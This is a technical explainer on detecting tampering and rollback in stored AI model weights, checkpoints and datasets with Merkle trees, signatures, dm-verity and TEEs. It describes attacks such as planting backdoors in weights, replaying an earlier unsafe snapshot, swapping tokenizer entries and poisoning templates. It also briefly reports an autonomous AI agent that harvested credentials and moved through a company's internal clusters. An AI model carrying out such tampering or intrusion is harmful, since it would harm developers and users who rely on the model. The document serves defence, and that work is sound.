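# Can Merkle trees with freshness checks detect tampering and checkpoint rollback in stored AI model weights?

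## Stored weights and what an attacker who controls the storage can do

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. Large language models have billions of them, and the largest have hundreds of billions or more. While a model runs, its weights are in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) that do the arithmetic. The rest of the time they are stored as files, usually on a storage system that many machines share over a network, and anyone who can change those files can change the model.

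A Merkle tree condenses a large body of data into one short value that changes whenever the data changes. Burke, Sheatsley and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Integrity Checking for Secure Cloud Disks*, call such trees the standard method for protecting the integrity of stored data (it is exactly what its owner wrote) and its freshness (it is the current version, not an earlier one). They studied ordinary cloud disks. Model weights come in much larger files, training rewrites them constantly, and thousands of accelerators may read them at once, so the method may not carry over.

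Tampering with weights is also hard to detect by inspecting them or testing the model. Nobody can tell that a changed weight is wrong by looking at it, whereas a programmer can read a changed line of source code. Google gave this as a reason for releasing a model-signing tool in April 2025, calling a model "an uninspectable collection of weights" that an attacker can tamper with to great effect. Testing the model's behaviour helps only if the tests include the inputs the attacker targeted.

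### What a developer stores

In each iteration of training, the model processes a batch of data, and the training program measures the error and computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce that error. A component called the optimizer then updates the weights. The usual optimizer, Adam, bases each update on two running averages it keeps for every weight, one of past gradients (the first moment) and one of their squares (the second moment). These averages and a high-precision copy of the weights make up the optimizer state. Leaving the averages out of a saved file can cause large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes, according to *LLMTailor* (2026), a paper on reducing the size of such files.

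Large training runs stop often. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 54-day period of Meta's Llama 3 training with 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected failures. Developers therefore save the state of a run at regular intervals as checkpoints. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that a checkpoint at ByteDance holds the weights, the optimizer state, the position in the training data, the state of the random-number generator, the step number and the learning-rate schedule. Each accelerator holds only part of this and writes its part, called a shard, to a shared file system. ByteDance has used its checkpointing system for a model with 405 billion weights on 8,960 GPUs.

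Recovery from failures accounts for only a small share of checkpoint loads. Over six months, Wan and colleagues counted how often jobs on their platform had to load a checkpoint into a different arrangement of GPUs from the one that wrote it. This happened 1,870 times when pre-training resumed, 13,080 times when a model passed to another stage of training, and 19,844 times for evaluation. These counts exclude loads into an unchanged arrangement. An altered or outdated file can enter the process at any load.

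Besides checkpoints, developers store the finished weights and the training data. Once training ends, the developer can run the model from the weights without the optimizer state. Machines only read the weight files from then on, and every machine that serves users needs all or part of a copy. Training datasets can be very large. DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Training jobs read a dataset piece by piece, typically in shuffled order, and the pieces may come from several providers.

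### The running example: 800 GB of weights, 5.6 TB per checkpoint

Take a model with 400 billion parameters. In the 16-bit format that is usual for computation each parameter occupies 2 bytes, so the weights come to 800 GB. A full checkpoint is seven times as large. Small updates would vanish in the rounding of a 16-bit number, so the optimizer works on a 32-bit copy of every weight, and it normally keeps its two moments at 32 bits as well. Han and colleagues give the total as 14 bytes per parameter:

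| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | For 400 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 0.8 TB |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 1.6 TB |
| First moment (average gradient) | 4 | 1.6 TB |
| Second moment (average squared gradient) | 4 | 1.6 TB |
| Total | 14 | 5.6 TB |

The data position, step number and other small items add almost nothing to the checkpoint's size. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) uses a figure of 16 bytes per parameter for memory during training, but that includes 2 bytes for the gradient. A checkpoint can omit the gradient because each iteration recomputes it.

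Fourteen bytes per parameter is standard, but some methods use less. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes an optimizer that stores each moment in 2 bytes or 1. If the checkpoint keeps the moments in that form, the example shrinks to 4 TB or 3.2 TB. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports checkpoints less than half the usual size. These methods leave a developer less to hash and store, but a checkpoint for a model this large still takes up terabytes.

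### Hashes, MACs, signatures and trusted hardware

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash (32 bytes for the common function SHA-256). Anyone can compute it, and the same data always gives the same hash. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, a system for checking models and datasets on GPUs, name the two properties that matter: it is difficult to find two inputs with the same hash (collision resistance) or an input that produces a given hash (preimage resistance). A developer who has recorded the hash of an 800 GB file can therefore recognise that file later. The hash has to be kept somewhere safe, because an attacker who replaces the file can also replace a hash stored next to it.

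A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag computed from the data and a secret key. Only someone who holds the key can compute or check the tag, so it can be stored next to the data on an untrusted disk. Disk-protection software commonly keeps one MAC for every 4 KB block. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MlsDisk*, put the extra space at about 0.4 per cent, which would be about 22 GB for the 5.6 TB checkpoint. A MAC does not show whether a block is current, so an old block stored with its old tag still passes the check.

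Only the signer holds the private key needed to create a digital signature. The signer publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this data. In practice the signer hashes the file and signs the hash. Digital signatures suit finished weights because a developer may publish them to thousands of users, who should be able to check a model without being able to forge one.

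A trusted execution environment (TEE), such as Intel SGX or AMD SEV, is a hardware feature that isolates a program and its memory from everyone else on the machine, including the machine's owner. A remote party cannot see inside a TEE, so it relies on attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the software running inside. If the statement matches the software it expects, the remote party can send the TEE a secret, such as the key to an encrypted disk. The isolation covers only memory, so any data the program needs after a restart must be stored on a disk outside the TEE, which the machine's owner controls.

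### The threat model

The threat model assumes an attacker who controls the storage. Burke and colleagues have in mind a malicious administrator at a cloud company, or another customer who has broken into the software that runs everyone's virtual machines. This attacker can read, change, swap, drop, record and replay anything on the disks or on the network that connects them. The attacker cannot alter the memory of the machines that train or serve the model, forge a MAC or a signature without the key, or find two files with the same hash.

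Xu and colleagues also let their attacker crash the trusted machine at any moment. This matters because a machine that has just restarted has lost what it held in memory and has to rely on what the disk returns. They do not try to prevent deletion, since an attacker who owns the disks can always wipe them and a hash check can only ensure that the loss is detected. Their model also excludes leaks through timing or access patterns, and employees who abuse their permission to write checkpoints, like the intern who, as Gan and Ghodsi recall, sabotaged models inside ByteDance. Guarding against such employees requires rules about who may approve a version, which a later section covers.

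Intrusions close to this threat model do happen. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a break-in at the company, which hosts a very large public collection of models and datasets. A malicious dataset ran code on a processing machine, and from there an autonomous AI agent system collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later disclosed that its own models were involved. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. That is reassuring, but it would be stronger evidence if every file matched a hash recorded before the break-in and kept out of the intruder's reach. The intruder also went beyond the threat model by running code on the company's own machines, and a check that runs on a compromised machine provides little assurance.

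### Four attacks on a weight file

An attacker can change a block by overwriting some of its weights, of which a 4 KB block holds 2,048 in the 16-bit example. The aim may be to make the model perform badly or to plant a backdoor, a change that leaves the model's behaviour normal until a chosen trigger appears in the input. Either a MAC or a hash stored where the attacker can't alter it exposes the change.

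An attacker can move a valid block to the wrong place, for example by copying a block of weights from the model's tenth layer over a block in its fortieth. The copied data is genuine and matches its MAC, so the check fails only if the MAC was computed over the block's address as well as its data. Careful designs include the address for this reason. An attacker can also swap whole shards in the same way.

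**Replaying one old block.** Suppose a training job saves its state at step 50,000 and overwrites the same file at step 51,000. An attacker who kept one block from the earlier save, along with its MAC, puts both back. The MAC still verifies because the key and address are correct, even though the block is out of date. The next job to load the file gets the weights from step 51,000 with one block from step 50,000. Burke and colleagues describe a variant in which the attacker leaves the weights alone and replays an old block of the file system's own records, restoring access permissions that the file's owner had withdrawn. They stress that checksums and keyed hashes alone do not stop this kind of replay. A Merkle tree stops it if the program reading the data has the tree's current top value.

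An attacker who restores the whole disk to an earlier date also restores the MACs, the tree and any top value that the developer kept on the same disk. The restored data is consistent because the disk was once in exactly that state. The virtual disk built by Xu and colleagues detects the replay of single blocks during operation, since the TEE holds the latest state in its memory, but an attacker can roll back the entire disk undetected while the TEE is off. Their proposed extension increases a number at every completed save, keeps a copy in a separate trusted store and compares the two after a restart. They ran their performance tests without it.

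### What an old checkpoint is worth to an attacker

A rollback attack restores an earlier valid version, and with AI models that version can be more dangerous. Anthropic said that early versions of Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025, had occasionally agreed to harmful requests, such as planning terrorist attacks, when given certain instructions. Further rounds of training largely resolved this. According to Fortune (2025), the problem mostly went away once the company restored a dataset that it had accidentally omitted from training. An attacker who replaced the final checkpoint with an early one would undo the correction, and one who silently dropped a dataset from storage might cause the same fault.

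Such versions are a normal by-product of development. In the system card released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that it takes snapshots at various points in training and that a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards also exists. Its testers used an earlier helpful-only snapshot to measure what the model could contribute to biological and chemical weapons. The developer has good reason to keep these files. If it signs or tags every snapshot in the same way, each will pass a check that verifies only that the file is genuine.

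Encryption can prevent an attacker from stealing such a snapshot, but it does not prevent replay. The attacker can return an encrypted file to its old place without being able to read it. The developer's own machines then decrypt the old model and serve it to users under the current name. Replay can also undo a security fix, such as training that made the model resist a known way around its safeguards. An attacker who only wants to do damage can set a training run back by a week, so that the developer loses a week of computing.

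The three kinds of stored data do not need the same protection, mainly because developers write and read them so differently.

| Stored data | Size in the example | How it is used | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | 800 GB | Written once, then read by every machine that serves the model | Integrity at each load; a way to know which release is current; the same version on all machines |
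| Training checkpoints | 5.6 TB each | Written throughout training; read after failures, for evaluation and for the next stage | Integrity across all shards, all from the same step; freshness at every restart; a permitted way back to an older state |
| Datasets | Independent of the number of parameters | Read piece by piece in shuffled order; sometimes extended or corrected | Integrity of each piece; assurance that no piece is missing; the intended version |

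## How a Merkle root reveals a changed weight

One hash of each whole file, kept in a safe place, would be enough to detect a change to finished weights, checkpoints or datasets. A Merkle tree detects the same changes by hashing the file in chunks, then hashing the hashes in pairs until only one is left. With the tree, a system can check or update part of a file without reading the rest.

### A tree over eight chunks

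For example, a 32 KiB weight file holds 16,384 weights of 16 bits each (1 KiB is 1,024 bytes). The developer cuts the file into eight 4 KiB chunks, d0 to d7, and hashes each one to get the leaves h0 to h7. Hashing neighbouring leaves in pairs gives four parents, A to D. Hashing those in pairs gives E and F, and hashing E and F together gives the root R, for a total of fifteen hashes.

```
                    R
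            ┌───────┴───────┐
            E               F
        ┌───┴───┐       ┌───┴───┐
        A       B       C       D
      ┌─┴─┐   ┌─┴─┐   ┌─┴─┐   ┌─┴─┐
      h0  h1  h2  h3  h4  h5  h6  h7
      │   │   │   │   │   │   │   │
      d0  d1  d2  d3  d4  d5  d6  d7
```

If an attacker changes one weight in d5, h5 changes, and with it C, F and R, while the other eleven hashes stay the same. A developer who kept only the 32 bytes of R can rebuild the tree from the stored file, see a different root and conclude that the file has changed.

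A program that needs only d5 can check it without reading the other seven chunks. The storage system supplies d5 along with h4, D and E, the neighbours of the path from h5 to the root. The program hashes d5 to get h5, then combines h4 with h5 to get C, C with D to get F, and E with F to get R. It then compares the result with the trusted root. The three hashes are called an inclusion proof. They can come from an untrusted disk, because a false one produces a different root.

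An update uses the same path. When the developer's program replaces d5, it must first check the old d5 and the three neighbours against the old root. It then recomputes h5, C, F and R, reusing those neighbours. If it skipped the check, an attacker could supply a false D, and the program would build it into the new root, approving altered versions of d6 and d7.

### Formulas for any number of chunks

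*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), a specification for public logs of website certificates, defines a Merkle tree over any number of entries. In the formulas below, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two byte strings end to end, and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values 0 and 1. D is a list of n chunks, and k is the largest power of two smaller than n.

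```
leaf(d)      = H(0x00 ‖ d)
parent(a, b) = H(0x01 ‖ a ‖ b)

root(D)      = leaf(d0)                                     if n = 1
             = parent(root(first k), root(other n − k))     if n > 1

proof(m, D)  = nothing                                      if n = 1
             = proof(m, first k), then root(other n − k)    if m < k
             = proof(m − k, other n − k), then root(first k)  if m ≥ k
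```

For chunk 5 of 8, the last formula gives h4, D, E, as in the example. When n is not a power of two, some branches are shorter. In a tree of seven leaves, the last leaf has no neighbour and moves up a level unchanged, so its proof contains two hashes instead of three. The longest proof has log₂ n hashes, rounded up, and updating one leaf requires recomputing that leaf and at most that many parents.

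The program that checks a proof also needs the chunk's position m and the number of chunks n. These determine whether each supplied hash goes on the left or the right. A genuine chunk in the wrong position therefore fails the check.

### Two files with the same root would expose a collision

If two different files had the same root, we could compare their trees node by node from the top, starting with two equal hashes. If the inputs to those hashes differ, they are a collision, meaning two inputs with the same hash. If the inputs are the same, the child hashes inside them also match, and we can repeat the comparison at either child.

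If the files have the same number of chunks, at least one chunk differs between them. Following the path down to that chunk either finds a collision on the way or ends at two equal leaf hashes computed from different chunks, which is also a collision. If the numbers of chunks differ, the trees have different shapes, so some path reaches a leaf in one tree where the other tree has a parent. Their hashes match, but the leaf's input starts with 0x00 and the parent's with 0x01, so this too is a collision.

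Anyone who makes an undetected change has therefore found a collision in H. Two different chunks that both pass inclusion proofs at the same position would also yield a collision.

SHA-256 has collisions because it has far more possible inputs than its 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs. Collision resistance is the assumption that nobody can find one. Trying inputs at random would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer can make, but nobody has proved that no faster method exists. *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT* (Alamgir, Nejati and Bright, 2024) attributes the trust in SHA-256 to the more than twenty years of intense scrutiny it has withstood.

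Cryptographers gauge SHA-256's safety margin by attacking versions with fewer steps. The full function processes each 64-byte block in 64 steps, and from 2013 until 2026 the best collision attack covered 31 of them. *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) described a 37-step attack that is not practical to run. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) achieved the first practical attack on 35 steps. A follow-up in June, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reduced the work for 36 steps to a feasible 2⁵⁸ or so operations. It also reached 38 steps of SHA-256, but that attack needs about 2¹⁰⁴ operations, which is infeasible.

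That is 26 steps short of the full function. AI systems have begun to contribute to this kind of research. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports new attacks on a signature scheme called HAWK and on a shortened version of the AES cipher, though neither is a hash function. A developer who plans to rely on a root for years should record which hash function produced it and be ready to rehash the files with a newer one while the old one is still secure.

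A collision would be most useful to an attacker who supplies part of the file. A contractor who fine-tunes a few layers, for example, could prepare two versions with the same hash, deliver the harmless one and swap in the other later. An attacker who sees only the finished weights has to match an existing hash, which takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts by random trial.

### Choosing the leaf size for 800 GB of weights

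The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model has to choose the chunk size for each leaf. The Linux feature *fs-verity*, which builds a Merkle tree for a single file, usually uses blocks of 4,096 bytes, according to its page in the kernel documentation. Other designs use chunks of about a megabyte.

| 800 GB of weights | 4 KiB leaves | 1 MiB leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Number of leaves | 195,312,500 | 762,940 |
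| Levels above the leaves | 28 | 20 |
| Longest inclusion proof | 896 bytes | 640 bytes |
| All hashes in the tree (32 bytes each) | 12.5 GB | 49 MB |
| Data to read and hash for one 4 KiB read | 4 KiB | 1 MiB |

The tree has almost twice as many hashes as leaves, so 195 million leaves need about 390 million hashes. For the full 5.6 TB checkpoint, the tree takes up 87.5 GB with small leaves and 342 MB with large ones.

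With smaller leaves, a program reads and hashes less data to check a small read. To check 4 KiB of data in a tree with 1 MiB leaves, it has to read and hash 256 times as much data as it needs. This matters on an ordinary disk, where programs constantly read small pieces, but it matters less for loading a model, because the program reads long stretches of the file.

Long reads take nearly the same work with either tree. If a program reads 1 MiB starting at a multiple of 1 MiB, it can compute the lowest eight levels of the tree with 4 KiB leaves itself. It then needs only 20 hashes from storage, the same number as with large leaves. Hashing the whole 800 GB file with the small-leaf tree requires SHA-256 to process about 5 per cent more 64-byte blocks than a single hash of the file.

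The main drawback of small leaves is therefore the 12.5 GB of hashes. A developer can avoid storing most of them by keeping only the upper levels, down to the nodes that each cover 1 MiB, and recomputing the rest when needed, but then a small read again requires hashing a full MiB. Leaves of 1 MiB are better for weights that machines load whole. Training is different because it rewrites nearly every leaf between checkpoints, which a later section covers.

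### Which attacks a whole-file hash, MACs and a tree detect

The previous section described four attacks: changing a block, moving a valid block, returning one old block, and restoring the whole disk to an earlier date. In the table, the hash and the root are stored where the attacker cannot alter them, and each MAC covers the block's address as well as its data.

| Check | Changed block | Moved block | One old block | Whole disk restored |
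|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hash of the whole file | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected if the trusted hash is the latest |
| One MAC per block | Detected | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| Merkle tree | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected if the trusted root is the latest |

A whole-file hash would detect every change that the tree detects, but the tree takes less computation to verify or update part of the file. With a single hash, an evaluation job that needs one layer has to hash all 800 GB to verify that layer, and a developer who changes one block has to rehash the whole file.

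A MAC takes even less work to check for a small read, since the program checks one tag and needs no path to a root. However, an attacker can replay an old block with its old tag. *Efficient Storage Integrity in Adversarial Settings* (Burke, Sheatsley and colleagues, 2025) points out that keeping every MAC in secure memory would prevent this, but there are too many of them. With 16-byte tags, the 800 GB of weights alone would need 3.1 GB of secure memory, whereas a root takes 32 bytes. The paper's disk design combines the two methods by using each block's MAC as a leaf of the Merkle tree.

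Like any hash, the root is useful only if an attacker cannot replace it along with the file. A signature on the root prevents a forged replacement, although an old root with its signature remains valid.

### Leaves that look like parents, and other ambiguities

The collision argument relied on the prefixes 0x00 and 0x01. Without them, an attacker could present a layer of hashes as data, producing a much shorter file with the same root as the eight-chunk file without finding a collision. The shorter file's four chunks would be h0‖h1, h2‖h3, h4‖h5 and h6‖h7. Hashing them gives A, B, C and D, and the rest of the tree is identical.

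In *Efficient Proofs of Retrievability with Public Verifiability for Dynamic Cloud Storage*, Sengupta and Ruj (2016) describe a Merkle tree that uses no prefixes and has the data items themselves as its lowest nodes. They state that nobody can feasibly add or modify an item without changing the root. This holds if the number of items is fixed. Otherwise, someone could replace eight items with the four hashes directly above them and keep the same root.

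An odd number of leaves can cause a similar problem. Some trees pair a leftover node with itself, so the three leaves a, b, c have the same root as the four leaves a, b, c, c. Someone could therefore repeat a file's last chunk without changing its root. Laurie and colleagues avoid this by moving the leftover node up unpaired. Recording the number of leaves, or including each chunk's position in its leaf, also works.

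Padding can also give two different files the same root. When the 800 GB file is split into 1 MiB chunks, the last chunk has only 475,136 bytes. If the program fills the rest of that chunk with zeros before hashing, the file has the same root as a longer file that actually ends in those zeros. The program should hash the last chunk at its true length or include the file's length in the commitment.

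A program also has to decide what counts as part of the file. In Hugging Face's *safetensors* format, which many developers use for weights, a file contains the header's length, the header and then the data. The header lists every tensor (a named array of weights, such as one matrix in one layer) with its data type, shape and position in the file. It may also contain a free-form field for notes and end in any number of spaces, so the header can change while the weights stay the same.

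A Merkle tree over a file's raw bytes covers the whole file, while a tree with one leaf per tensor covers only the tensors. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) reported that anyone could append data to a safetensors file without making it invalid. A tree over the tensors alone would have missed the addition. The format now forbids bytes that belong to no tensor, but the header still has a notes field, so a developer who relies on that field needs to give the header its own leaf.

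The tokenizer and the configuration are usually stored in separate files from the weights. The tokenizer converts text into the numbers that the model processes and converts the output back. An attacker who swaps its entries for "yes" and "no" can make the model print the opposite of the answer it computed, while every weight still passes the check. A top-level tree can cover these files too, with a leaf for every file in the release that contains the file's name and its hash or root.

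### The same weights in a different file

Converting a model from one file format to another changes its bytes without changing its weights. A tree over the raw bytes then has a different root, so comparing the two roots can't show that the models match. Canonical serialization solves this by turning the model into bytes in one fixed way before hashing, regardless of the file format.

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses Merkle trees to check models that run on other people's hardware. The program reads the named tensors from PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, and sorts them alphabetically by name. It then uses SHA-256 to hash each tensor's raw bytes together with its data type, shape and stride. These hashes are the leaves of a tree whose root commits to the weights. A second tree covers the model's graph, which consists of the model's operations and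 the connections between them.

The extra fields in a leaf are there because the same bytes can represent different tensors:

- **Data type:** the 16 bits 0x3F80 represent 1.0 in the bfloat16 format and 1.875 in the ordinary half-precision format.
- **Shape:** 64 numbers can form an 8 × 8 matrix or a 4 × 16 one.
- **Stride:** this gives the distance in memory from one row or column to the next, and it distinguishes a square matrix from its transpose when both use the same bytes.

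Including the stride gives the same matrix different leaves if one program stores it row by row and another stores it column by column. The safetensors format avoids this problem by allowing only packed, row-by-row storage. A program can also avoid it by rearranging every tensor into that layout before hashing.

The leaf formula in *TAO* does not include the tensor's name. If an attacker swaps two different tensors, their leaves change places and the root changes. Renaming a tensor without changing the tensors' alphabetical order does not change the weight root. The graph tree has to reveal the renaming, which it can do where an operation refers to the tensor by name. Including the name in the leaf is simpler and does not depend on a second tree.

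The separate leaves are useful when someone disputes a result. The parties narrow the disagreement to smaller and smaller parts of the model, using inclusion proofs to check the weights in each part against the root. For Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, Yao and colleagues needed 13 steps to reach a single operation. They allow small differences in the outputs because different GPUs round differently, but the weights must match exactly.

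Changing the precision of the weights changes the root, even under canonical serialization. Rounding 32-bit weights to 16 bits produces different numbers, so the root should change. Widening 16-bit weights to 32 bits preserves every value, but the root still changes because the bytes and data type are different. A developer who serves a model in several precisions therefore needs a root for each. Someone who has the verified original can check a converted copy by repeating the conversion, if the conversion is deterministic.

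### Finding the altered tensor

A mismatched root shows that something changed, and the tree can also help locate the change. If the developer has kept the original tree, a program can rebuild the tree from the suspect file, then compare the two from the root down, following only the branches whose hashes differ. Finding one changed chunk among 195 million takes 28 levels of comparison. The program then has the chunk's number, which an engineer still has to match to a part of the model.

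Ali and Cassioli (2026), in *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity*, build the tree so that tracing a change leads to a tensor's name. Their program reads the header of a safetensors file and hashes each tensor's bytes. It then hashes the result with the tensor's name, data type and shape to form a leaf. Finally, it sorts the leaves by name and builds the tree. Labels such as "tensor:" and "node:" serve the same purpose as the 0x00 and 0x01 prefixes. The tree pairs a leftover node with itself, but this is harmless for tensors because each leaf contains a name and a valid file never repeats one.

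They compared this design with an ordinary tree over 1 MB chunks on three synthetic models. They ran eight trials per model, changing one random byte of tensor data in each trial.

| Model file | Tensors left to inspect, ordinary tree | Tensors left to inspect, tensor tree | Build time, ordinary tree | Build time, tensor tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tensors, 140 KB | 5 | 1 | 0.5 ms | 1.6 ms |
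| 20 tensors, 526 KB | 20 | 1 | 1.2 ms | 4.7 ms |
| 80 tensors, 1.94 MB | 40.5 on average | 1 | 2.9 ms | 16.5 ms |

The tensor tree identified the right tensor every time. Ali and Cassioli note that this follows from the design, since every tensor has its own leaf, and that the trials only confirm that the program works. The comparison also favors the tensor tree, because the two smaller files fit into a single 1 MB chunk, so the ordinary tree could not narrow the search for them.

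In further tests, the program located two tensors changed at once, and a tensor converted from 32 to 16 bits. It reported a renamed tensor under its new name but did not identify the change as a renaming.

Building the tensor tree took 3.3 to 5.7 times as long as building the ordinary one. The ratio will probably be smaller for large models. In all three files the extra time was about 0.2 milliseconds per tensor, which suggests a fixed delay for each tensor rather than slower hashing. If the 800 GB model had 1,000 tensors, that would add about 0.2 seconds to a job that takes minutes or more. But the tests stopped at 2 MB, so nobody has yet measured this design on a model of realistic size.

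The program needs authentic data to compare against in order to locate a change. The prototype downloads a good copy of the whole file and checks it against the trusted root, which would mean downloading another 800 GB in the running example. Ali and Cassioli suggest publishing the leaf hashes instead. These total 32 KB for 1,000 tensors, and anyone can check them against the root.

They also concede that a signed list of those hashes would locate a changed tensor just as well without a tree. The tree saves little with so few leaves. Each leaf would cover 800 MB on average, and a program that needs a small part of a tensor would have to hash all of it. The obvious improvement is to build a tree over each tensor's 1 MiB chunks and put its root in the tensor's leaf. Ali and Cassioli already do something similar for tables by giving every column its own subtree.

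Tensor leaves also help when a developer stores many variants of one model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) estimates that hashing 10,000 variants of 50 GB each, one after another on ordinary processors, would take 50 to 100 hours. It proposes verifying the layers that variants share only once. This can fail in a tree over raw chunks. If one variant's header is a few bytes longer, all the data after it shifts and every later chunk has a different hash. A tensor's leaf stays the same wherever the tensor sits in the file.

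## What a signature on model weights proves

A program that has the right root can tell whether a file matches it, but it needs a signature to tell who chose the root. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), treats a signature as a claim by some identity A that model X has a certain hash. A false claim verifies just as well as a true one, so users have to decide whether they trust A.

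### The signed list of files

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a format for this purpose, OpenSSF Model Signing or OMS. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe it, the developer stores one small signature file next to the model. It has three layers:

```
bundle
├── public key or certificate, and any log entry
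└── envelope
    ├── signature over the statement
    └── statement
        ├── config.json             SHA-256 hash
        ├── tokenizer.json          SHA-256 hash
        ├── weights-001             SHA-256 hash
        └── ...
```

Sigstore's signing library makes one hash per file by default. It can also hash a large file in 1 GB pieces, which is faster because the pieces can be hashed in parallel, according to its *model_signing.hashing* documentation. For 800 GB of weights, this would produce a flat list, not a tree, of about 800 hashes totaling about 26 KB. CoSAI notes that the signer can also compute a root over the list, so that other documents can refer to the model by a single hash.

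One signature covers the whole list to stop someone from mixing files from different versions. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if each file were signed separately, the mixed files would each still verify.

Like the top-level tree in the previous section, the list has to cover more than the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates that wrap a user's input. The attack works if the developer has signed only the weights, but not if the developer has also signed the templates and metadata and the serving machine checks all of them. The library skips Git's housekeeping files by default and lets users exclude other paths, and the signature doesn't protect anything they exclude.

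### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

A developer can sign with an ordinary private key, or with a key that a company certificate vouches for. Either way, someone has to keep the key secret for as long as users trust it. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, offers an alternative based on identities. Sigstore's *Security model* and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describe the steps:

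1. The training job, or a developer, logs in with an identity provider such as Google or GitHub and receives a token.
2. The signing program creates a new key pair in memory and never writes the private key to disk.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the identity to the public key. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model, and the authority must publish it in a log.
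4. The program signs the list of hashes.
5. The program records the signature and certificate in a second public log, called Rekor, which accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones.

Rekor keeps its entries in a Merkle tree and signs the tree together with the time. The developer can therefore store an inclusion proof in the signature file. A user who checks the proof learns that the developer signed while the certificate was valid, so the signature still verifies after the certificate expires.

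### Checking the signature before loading

The verifying program first checks the signature and the log entry, then hashes the model's files again and compares the hashes with the list. Red Hat's engineers tried this on a small IBM model. Verification succeeded at first, then failed after they deleted the configuration file.

The user has to tell the program which identity to expect. IBM, for example, instructs users of its Granite models to require a signature from a particular IBM address. Without that requirement, an attacker could sign an altered model from any account and the signature would be valid.

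CoSAI recommends checking the signature immediately before the model is loaded from disk into memory. A missing signature has to count as a failure, since an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature file. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) proposes this rule for KServe, a widely used platform for running models on clusters. If the signature is missing or the checking program crashes, the model does not start. An attacker can therefore easily keep a service offline, which Kliukovkin accepts as better than loading an unverified model.

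### Who signs models and who checks them

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all of its own models in the NGC Catalog with OMS since March 2025. IBM signs Granite models but still labels the feature experimental. Red Hat offers a technology preview of a tool that checks a model's signature before a program on a cluster can use the model.

Checking signatures is less common than signing. Kliukovkin found in July 2026 that operators who serve models still had to arrange verification by hand, and the KServe design was only a proposal. According to the abstract of *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster*, a June 2026 DevConf.CZ talk, developers routinely sign and verify container images (packaged software), but AI models "almost never" get the same treatment.

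*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen and Le, 2026) examines how open-source projects use 16,977 models that a security database had flagged as vulnerable. More than 5,000 code repositories referred to at least one of them, and Nguyen and Le found no evidence that the code verified where a model came from. Projects that use flagged models are probably less careful than average, so the result may not hold for other projects.

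Many users also run a file that the developer never signed. To fit a model on a smaller machine, they download a quantized copy, in which someone, usually not the original developer, has rounded the weights to fewer bits, often four. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most popular repositories of such copies. None recorded enough about the conversion for a user to repeat it exactly and so link the copy to the signed original.

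Some of the copies can be reproduced. For four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai worked out two settings that the publishers had left out: a compiler option and, for some models, the precision of each tensor. With these settings, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on ordinary Intel-type processors. A fuller record would have let users check many of these copies, though an older release could not be reproduced even with the extra information.

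### A disk that checks every block it reads

An attacker who controls the disk can change a file after the signature check. Linux's dm-verity feature checks data each time a program reads it from the disk. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page describes a read-only disk with a Merkle tree over its blocks, which are usually 4 KiB each. When a program reads a block, the kernel (the core of the operating system) hashes it and checks the hash up the tree to the root. If the check fails, the program gets a read error instead of the data.

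Each node in this tree covers 128 hashes instead of two. For 800 GB of weights, the hashes take up about 6.3 GB, half as much as in the two-way tree of the previous section.

The guarantee depends on how the operator configures dm-verity. One option logs a damaged block and returns it anyway. Another checks each block only on the first read, which misses changes made while the machine is running. The kernel must also receive the root hash from a trusted source.

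Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models inside TEEs, uses dm-verity to show customers which weights it serves. Attestation alone does not do this. It covers the software present when the machine starts, and the weights load later. Tinfoil's tool, Modelwrap, connects the two:

1. It downloads a specific version of a model from Hugging Face, checks the files and packs them into a read-only disk image. Anyone who repeats the process gets the same image.
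2. It builds the tree and publishes the root.
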